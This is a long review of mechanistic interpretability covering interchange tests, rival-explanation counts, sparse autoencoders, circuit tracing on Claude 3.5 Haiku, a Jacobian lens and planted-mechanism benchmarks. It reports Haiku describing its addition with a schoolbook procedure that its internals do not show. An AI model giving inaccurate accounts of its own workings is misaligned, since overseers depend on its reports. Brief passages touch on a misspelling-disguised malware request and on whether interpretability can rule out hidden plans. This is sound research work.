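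Because the proof is about the network's actual weights, a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it will usually produce a useless one, such as an accuracy of at least zero. The test is therefore demanding, though more than one explanation might pass it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also didn't know of a way to get useful guarantees for much larger networks.

They also mention a case where researchers needed such a test. Two teams studied the same network, trained on a task related to modular addition, and published explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

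### An interchange test

To compare explanations systematically, we need an exact definition of when an algorithm matches a network. One widely used definition is causal abstraction. Here an explanation consists of an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

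Network A from the exclusive-or example illustrates this. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. We count outputs above ½ as 1 and all others as 0. The proposed algorithm has two variables. EITHER is true if at least one input is 1, and BOTH is true if both inputs are 1. The algorithm outputs 1 if EITHER is true and BOTH is false. Under the proposed map, EITHER is true when h₁ is above zero, and BOTH is true when h₂ is above zero.

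An interchange test copies an activation from one run into another:

1. Run the network on the inputs 1, 1 and note that h₂ is 1.
2. Run it on 0, 1, where h₁ is 1 and h₂ would normally be 0, but set h₂ to the 1 from the other run.
3. The output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as 0.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. EITHER is true, from the inputs 0, 1, and BOTH is true, from the inputs 1, 1, so the answer is 0.

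The two agree, and their agreement is informative because both would have given 1 without the change. Each of the two runs has four possible inputs, which makes 16 such tests for each variable. Network A passes all 32 tests for the two variables. Researchers call the proportion of tests passed the interchange intervention accuracy.

The tests can also rule out algorithms. Network B computes exclusive or by checking whether only x₁ is 1 or only x₂ is 1. Network A can't use this algorithm, because its hidden units have the same activations for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, so no map from those activations could distinguish the two cases.

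### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained networks on logical functions of two inputs and used a computer to search through the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three units each, and they searched it in two ways.

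One search began with circuits. For every subset of the network's units and connections, the researchers removed the rest and checked whether the remainder still computed exclusive or (XOR) perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in the perfect circuits as a logic gate, a rule such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

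The other search began with algorithms, in this case two logical formulas for exclusive or. The goal was to find units that could stand for the formulas' variables and pass every interchange test. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues repeated this with other functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because they skipped the larger circuits to save time. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

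These numbers show that the usual criteria are too weak for such networks. But they don't show that each network has thousands of mechanisms, or that nobody could find out which explanation is right.

Some of the explanations seem to differ only in their labels. For one network, the researchers list four formulas that passed, including "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". One unit stands for "not both" in the first formula and "both" in the second, while another stands for "at least one" in the first and "neither" in the second. Swapping the names of true and false for these two units turns one explanation into the other, so no experiment could separate them. The researchers meant to leave out trivial variations, but they seem to have included one here.

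Other pairs differ in substance, but only in situations that never arise. One circuit in the same network has 24 readings. Two units, C and D, feed its output unit. In one reading the output unit computes "not C", and in another it computes "D and not C". These two differ only when C and D are both off, which never happens.

| Inputs | C | D | not C | D and not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
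| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings disagree only when C and D are both 0, and no input makes that happen. The circuit search checked readings only against activations that occur in normal runs, so both passed. An investigator could test the readings where they disagree by setting both units to their low values and looking at the output.

Exclusive or also gives an explanation very little to fit. It has four possible inputs, and each explanation only has to predict whether an activation is above or below some threshold. The explanation of Nanda's network had to fit thousands of sums and predict actual quantities. One of Méloux's results supports this view. When the team trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four.

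Even so, some of the differences between the explanations are real. In the network with four successful formulas, either of two units could stand for "at least one". An engineer who wants to edit the network has to know which one to change, or whether to change both.

### Maps that make anything match

Interchange tests are only as strict as the limits on the map between activations and variables. The map was very simple in the example with EITHER and BOTH, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task.

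The trick is to use the map as a lookup table. Suppose that every input produces a different pattern of activations in the hidden layer. A researcher lists each pattern next to the values that the algorithm's variables have for that input. Interchange tests also require combinations of values that no input produces. For each of these, the researcher picks an unused pattern that happens to lead to the output the algorithm requires, and adds it to the table. The network then passes every test, whatever the algorithm is, because the researcher chose the patterns to make it pass.

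The proof assumes that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm, that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, that every layer has activation patterns leading to each possible output, and that there are enough units to hold the algorithm's variables. Network A fails the second assumption, which is why even an unrestricted map could not make it match network B's method. Sutter and colleagues considered their assumptions reasonable for ordinary networks. They also tested flexible maps on language models with random weights and reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, even though the models could not do the task.

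Such an author can't fail the tests, just like the decipherer who may pick a new substitution for every character, so we learn nothing about the network when the author passes them.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps. Many researchers allow only linear ones, in which each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. This restriction makes sense because units in the next layer also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could not easily use a variable that no weighted sum can recover. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and if a network stores something in a more complicated way, the restriction may lead researchers to reject the right algorithm. Testing the map on inputs that weren't used to construct it would also help. This would expose a pure code book, but not a map complicated enough to carry out the algorithm by itself.

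### Asking more of an explanation

Another remedy is to require an explanation to pass several tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two tests that researchers apply to circuits, besides checking that the circuit gives the same answers as the network. A circuit is complete if removing any of its parts has about the same effect on the circuit as removing them from the whole network has on the network. It is minimal if every part matters, at least when some of the others have been removed.

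These tests would shorten Méloux's lists. Minimality excludes a circuit with a useless connection. Completeness excludes a circuit that omits a backup mechanism. If two mechanisms each compute the answer, a circuit with only one of them passes the basic test, but silencing that mechanism disables the circuit and leaves the network working. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that there may be no circuit that fully satisfies all the criteria, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

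In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi define what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network at all. They set four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, as opposed to a larger system that uses the network. This excludes explanations that rely on a model's written reasoning.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
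- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions.

They compare the features in such explanations to subatomic particles, since researchers have to posit both to explain what they can see. They also distinguish an explanation that only predicts a network's outputs from one that matches its activations at every layer. They call this match explanatory faithfulness and cite the account of Nanda's network as an example.

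Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. They use a version of the no-miracles argument. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly describe what the network does. The base-rate objection applies here too, and for Méloux's networks somebody has counted the rival explanations. So many pass the tests that it would be no miracle for a false one to pass. Nobody has counted the rivals for modular addition, but it is much harder to see how a false explanation could fit 1.4 million scores with five adjustable numbers. So the argument is good for some networks and bad for others, much as Devitt thought that the case for realism depends on the particular explanation.

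If several valid explanations remain, *Evaluating Explanations* proposes choosing among them by their virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. It collects about a dozen from the philosophy of science. Falsifiability doesn't help much with the choice, since all four methods rated in the paper do well on it. The paper gives most weight to three other virtues, including simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made. Nanda's discovery about the stages of training seems to me a good example of fruitfulness.

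The third is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the quantity

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that an explanation E gives to the observations and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity. For Zhong's network with equal weights, the Clock formula does badly by this standard. Multiplying it by |cos((A − B)/2)| raises the share of variation it explains from 75 to 99 per cent, at the cost of one short expression and no extra adjustable numbers.

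Virtues such as simplicity are a poor substitute for a feasible test. The reading "not C" is simpler than "D and not C", and both fit all the normal runs. But if someone set C and D to 0 and the output was 0, the simpler reading would be wrong. There is also no agreed way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that one can use the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and that these measures can rank explanations differently.

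### Settling for prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Perhaps researchers should ask only that an explanation help them predict and control a network. This resembles van Fraassen's view that a theory need only get the observable facts right.

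Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out that interchange tests, which copy activations between runs, can switch on parts of a network that play no role in its normal operation. An explanation could then pass these tests and still misdescribe the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and manipulate what the network does.

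That defence is fair if people will only make the kinds of changes they have already tested. But engineers usually want an explanation so they can deal with new situations, where rival explanations are most likely to disagree. Someone with two readings of a circuit can use either one as long as they never set both C and D to 0. If a later edit to the network makes both units 0, only one reading will correctly predict what happens.

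In a small network, anyone can set both units to 0 and see which reading is right, so there is little reason to choose a reading without running the experiment. Méloux and colleagues could count the rival explanations because their networks had so few units, and they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. Nobody can list the alternatives in a large model, so a researcher who finds one good explanation of part of it usually doesn't know how many others would have passed the same tests.

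## Large language models: features that are not read off directly

Méloux and colleagues could search through thousands of explanations of a small network because they knew what its parts were. In a large language model, researchers first have to work out what to count as a part. The developer can print every activation, but a single unit is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so units make poor parts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead defines a feature as a direction in the network's activations, which is a fixed mixture of many units' values that researchers have to infer.

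### Three features in two numbers

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units and uses each unit for many features.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents three features of a text: whether it is about sport, whether it is in French and whether it contains computer code. The layer can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120° between them. Sport is (1, 0), French is (−0.5, 0.87) and code is (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations for a text are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer can then get a reading for each feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

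| Features present | Activations | Sport reading | French reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sport and French | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, replacing negative readings with zero recovers it exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Neither activation stands for a single feature. The second, for example, is positive for French and negative for code.

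Real layers have thousands of activations. In a layer with 4,096, a feature along one randomly chosen direction typically adds only about 1/64 of its strength to the reading along another. The layer can therefore hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

The activations alone don't show which features produced them. Sport and French at strength 1 give (0.5, 0.87), but so do sport and French at strength 2 with code at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. An investigator also doesn't know the features' directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds both the directions and the strengths, on the assumption that few features are active at a time.

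It is a small, separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model. Given a list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training adjusts its weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a longer list, z, with one number for each candidate feature. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. W_enc contains the encoder's weights, and b and c are constants. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

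The first term of the loss L is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and the decoder's reconstruction, x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. They also have to limit the length of the directions in W_dec, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making z smaller and the directions longer.

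Both ways of producing (0.5, 0.87) reconstruct it perfectly, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 5λ. The first therefore has the lower loss, even though it is the wrong one if the text did contain some code. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which studies a transformer trained on neural recordings, drops the penalty and instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the k largest numbers in z.

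Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped establish this method. But the label doesn't explain how the model uses the feature.

### From features to a graph

Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 tried to trace how features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The method has five steps:

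1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of a layer and predicts the layer's output. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token.
2. Substitute these features for the model's ordinary layers, leaving the attention layers in place. The result is the replacement model.
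3. Correct the replacement model for one particular prompt. The researchers fix its attention at the values that the original model computed, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.
4. Draw an attribution graph, whose points are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature at its tail times the weight connecting it to the feature at its head. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 thus contributes 1.5, and the total of such contributions determines whether the next feature is active.
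5. Remove the points and arrows that matter least, then group features with related meanings by hand.

Without corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out easy predictions. The corrections guarantee that a replacement matches the original exactly on its prompt, so that match is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

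In one example, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", but there was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer.

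### A rhyme chosen in advance

In another test, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

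When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In one experiment they made the same kind of change at each token in turn, and it affected the final word only at the line break. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One line they present as a success ends with "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

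These experiments support the claim that a representation of a line's final word exists before the line begins and influences the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found features representing the final word this early in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their transcoder lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

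The graph for 36 + 59 had several parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these paths gave 95.

The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why some such intermediate step is necessary. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Let f(a, b) be the amount by which that sum exceeds the threshold for the numbers a and b. Each number makes its own contribution to f, so

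f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

To detect a sum of 5 in one step, a feature would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network can avoid this mistake by first recognising particular pairs of numbers.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a final digit disrupted the path for final digits and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Reversing the features for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing those for the 9 should have produced 92, but it produced 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against making too much of such numbers.

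Better evidence came from texts that contain no sums. The feature for "6 and 9" was also active in a list of citations, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels implied. They had not expected arithmetic there when they labelled the feature.

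When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Nothing in training forced the two to agree, so Haiku's explanation, though good evidence of how people describe addition, is poor evidence of how the model does it.

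### Prompts on which the method failed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. For example, a text might mention Aunt Sally and later break off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". But it leaves out the interesting step, in which attention picks out that word because it followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly showed that the model chose the option marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

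Error nodes cause other failures. Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with misspellings and odd capital letters. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because almost everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the corrected replacement for the 18-layer model predicts the effects of changes, by making the same change in both models and comparing the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. A graph may therefore correctly show which features promote which others but poorly predict the effects of a change many layers later.

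### Whether the dictionary finds parts or makes them

Some critics doubt that the features are parts of the model, partly because features can seem meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Researchers often score features automatically by having a language model describe a feature from some texts that activate it, then measuring how well the description predicts which other texts activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained networks from networks with random weights.

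A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a dictionary can find a direction that is active only on "rabbit". The description "the word rabbit" would then get an excellent score even though the network had learned nothing about rabbits, because the score would reflect a regularity in the text.

Defenders can reply that scores were never the main evidence. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effects of interventions on the model's output. A random network could contain a direction for Texas, but nobody could make it answer "Sacramento" by swapping that direction for another, because it has no information about capitals. This is a good defence of the features in the Dallas graph, but it doesn't apply to the millions of features that nobody has tested by intervention.

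*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, another paper from 2025, reports that dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. If features were parts already in the model, one would expect repeated searches to find the same ones. Perrin's case for molecules depended on very different experiments agreeing about one number, but here even a single method gives different lists when it is used twice on the same data.

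A possible reply is that the dictionaries differ because each is an incomplete sample. Ameisen and colleagues say that theirs are too small to include every concept the model might represent. Two surveys of a rainforest would also list different insects, but that wouldn't make the insects artefacts of the nets. If incomplete sampling explains the differences, larger dictionaries should increasingly agree, and each should include the features that smaller ones found.

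A larger dictionary may replace a general feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them. The features also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew, and no dictionary size is obviously the right one.

The sparsity penalty can cause this by itself, as the example with sport, French and code shows. Suppose an autoencoder has three features and uses the readings in the table, with negative ones set to zero. For a French text about sport, the sport and French features are both active at half strength, which gives a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a penalty of λ. Now suppose the autoencoder has a fourth feature, "French sport", with direction (0.5, 0.87). If each feature's output is twice its reading minus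 1, again with negative values set to zero, only the new feature is active on this text. The error falls to zero and the penalty is still λ. But the sport feature no longer responds to French texts about sport, so it now means "sport, except in French", even though the model being studied hasn't changed.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that this is a serious limitation. They reply that a model can have concepts at several levels of generality, and that researchers need hierarchical dictionaries. Until these exist, they group narrow features by hand. This often works, but the list of parts then depends partly on the judgement of whoever does the grouping.

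Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can also work through a path the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation p is 1 when the input is about Texas and −1 when it is about California, but nothing later in the network depends on p. Another activation, q, is always 0 in normal runs, though changing it would change the answer. A researcher who treats p + q as a single feature finds that it distinguishes the two states. To change its value from 1 to −1, she shifts p and q equally, which takes them from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The answer changes because of q, and she wrongly concludes that the model uses her feature to represent which state the input is about.

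Unusually strong interventions increase this risk. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is automatic, because their procedure fixes certain activations at the values the graph predicts. They point out this problem, which is one reason they rely on the model's final output. They also chose labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results, but this doesn't show which path an effect took.

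### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which avoids some of these problems. For each word or other token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. They did this without training a dictionary.

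The calculation starts with a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and token position t. This alters the activations in the final layer, both at t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is a table that gives the size of each such effect, per unit of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Combining this table with the weights of the model's last layer gives one direction per token. The researchers call the whole procedure the Jacobian lens. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The vocabulary fixes the number of directions, so there is no dictionary size to choose. There is also no training run whose result could vary.

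The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers when the model reads the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. When the team swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The table gives results from larger experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Intervention | Result |
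|---|---|
| Swap the unstated step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | The predicted answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" in questions about Spanish passages | The model named French as the language, but still continued the passage in Spanish |
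| Remove the ten strongest lens directions at each token | At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while tasks such as judging sentiment hardly suffered |

The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, 8. To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

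They also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the activations. For each unstated concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part made of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the lens directions.

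This method partly addresses the problem of unused paths. An activation like p, which nothing depends on, would have no effect on the output and so no weight in a lens direction. An activation like q could still have weight, because the Jacobian measures what a change would do, whether or not that change ever occurs. A swap might therefore exaggerate how much the model normally relies on a direction.

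A feature can be present and accurate without contributing to what the model is doing, so researchers need to intervene as well as read activations. In the Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. When the model had to name the language, or an author who wrote in it, the swap changed the answer to match the new word. But the swap made hardly any difference when the model had to continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language.

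This division might help explain Haiku's mistaken account of its addition. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can use the length of a line to decide where to break it without the number appearing in the lens, although the number does appear there when someone asks for it. If Haiku's tables of digits also work outside the lens directions, the model may be unable to report them and may give the schoolbook explanation instead. Nobody has tested this on the 2025 example. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens did show Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

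Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the lens directions to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and reasoning. The paper contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the adjustments that maintain a person's posture. It takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison with a global workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but the interventions can be judged without deciding whether that comparison holds.

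The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together without showing how the model relates them. Some of its readings make no sense to anyone. Even in the larger models, 30 per cent of the swaps in two-step questions failed.

### Parts, summaries or tools

On a realist view, features are parts of the model as cells are parts of an animal. Lindsey and colleagues adopt this as a hypothesis, though they admit that biologists can define a cell clearly and they cannot do the same for a feature. Manipulation supports the realist view, as it did for atoms, because replacing Texas features with California features changes the answer in the expected way. Agreement between instruments also supports it, since the transcoder showed a rhyme word in Haiku before the line began, and in 2026 the lens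 showed the same thing in a newer model. After a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and replacing it with "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light".

The realist has more trouble saying how many features a model has. The count depends on the size of the dictionary and on λ, both of which the researcher chooses, whereas two biologists who count the cells in a worm should get the same number.

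If features are useful summaries, this is to be expected. They would be like contour lines on a map, which a surveyor can draw for every 10 metres of height or every 50. Either interval can give a correct map, but a line in the wrong place is still a mistake. Similarly, the same network can have more than one correct summary. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe addition in terms of approximate sizes and tables of digits, while other researchers describe addition in language models in terms of the repeating waves of the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same method, and they don't claim that theirs is the most economical way to divide it up.

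One can also treat features as tools and judge them only by what they achieve. Lindsey and colleagues lean this way when they compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. How good a tool has to be depends on the job. An intervention that usually works is good enough for changing the last word of a poem. Somebody who wants to establish that a model has no hidden plan needs a method that misses nothing important. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming this for the lens, noting that a bad habit might become automatic and bypass the lens directions. Someone who treats features as tools therefore still has to ask what the tool leaves out, which is a question about the model's actual mechanism.

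The contour-line view fits the evidence on dictionaries best, because it allows for features that split as the dictionary grows and still treats some features as mistaken. But some findings in these studies seem to be more than summaries. Haiku seems to have an internal state that represents Texas, which it uses to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". This would still hold if another dictionary divided the Texas feature into five, provided that changing all five together still produced "Sacramento". The case for treating individual features as parts of the model would be much stronger if dictionaries of different sizes, trained separately, made the same accurate predictions about an intervention's effect many layers later.

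## Networks with a planted mechanism: checking the methods against the answer

Jonas and Kording could tell how far their methods fell short because engineers knew how the chip worked. Nobody has a comparable design for a commercial language model, because its weights come from training. But researchers can build a network around a mechanism they have chosen and then test whether a method finds it.

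### Compiling a program into weights

A compiler normally turns a human-readable program into instructions for a processor. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes one that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. An operation on single tokens becomes an ordinary layer of units, and an operation that averages a value over selected positions in the text becomes an attention layer. The compiler reserves separate activations for each variable and puts the operations in a workable order.

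One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It has three steps:

1. Set is_x to 1 if the letter is x, and to 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

For the text "xacx", this gives:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

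The compiled transformer has four layers. The first and last do nothing, and are there only because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention layers with ordinary ones. The second layer computes is_x, and the third, an attention layer, does the averaging.

Anyone could tell from the outputs that the network computes the fraction of x's. A correct description of the mechanism would also have to include that the second layer marks the x's, the third averages those marks over all positions up to the current one, and the other two layers do nothing.

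It would also have to exclude close rivals. The network has 14 activations for each letter, and 12 of them hold the input. One of those 12 is already 1 whenever the letter is x, so a rival explanation could be that the third layer averages this activation directly and the second layer is idle as well. This explanation predicts the right answer for every text, but an intervention can show that it is wrong. Setting is_x to 1 at the letter a while the compiled network runs on "xacx" changes its fractions to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. If the rival explanation were right, the intervention would not change the fractions.

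Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share an activation, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. For the fraction program, 6 numbers worked about as well as the original 14.

The researchers had less success compressing a network that sorts numbers. The compressed network was almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled network. It seems to have stored each number's destination as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network had a separate activation for every possible destination. The researchers had compiled the network so that they would have an exact record of how it worked, and they no longer had one for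 the compressed version.

### Training a network to have a chosen circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to implement a circuit chosen in advance. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they ran interchange tests, which copy a part's activations from one run into another, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's.

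A network can pass these tests even when parts with no assigned step affect its output. Suppose one unit should compute 3x + 2, and the output is the sum of that unit and two spare units, which hold x and −x. The spare units cancel out, so the network always gives the right answer and passes every test on the assigned unit. But replacing one spare unit's value with its value from a run with a different x changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also interfered with the spare parts during training and penalised any effect on the output.

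They made 86 small transformers in this way, 85 of them from Tracr programs. They plotted the weights of one, and the distribution was much closer to an ordinarily trained network's than to a compiled one's. The answer key still isn't perfect, because a spare part that always adds the same amount passes the stricter tests, since copying its output between runs changes nothing. Setting spare parts to zero did change some outputs. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely correct, though the test is widely considered unreliable.

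Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method in effect ranks a network's connections by how strongly they seem to belong to the circuit. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Some of the methods rely on gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change.

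| Method | How it judges connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Interferes with each one and measures the effect | Best, or tied for best |
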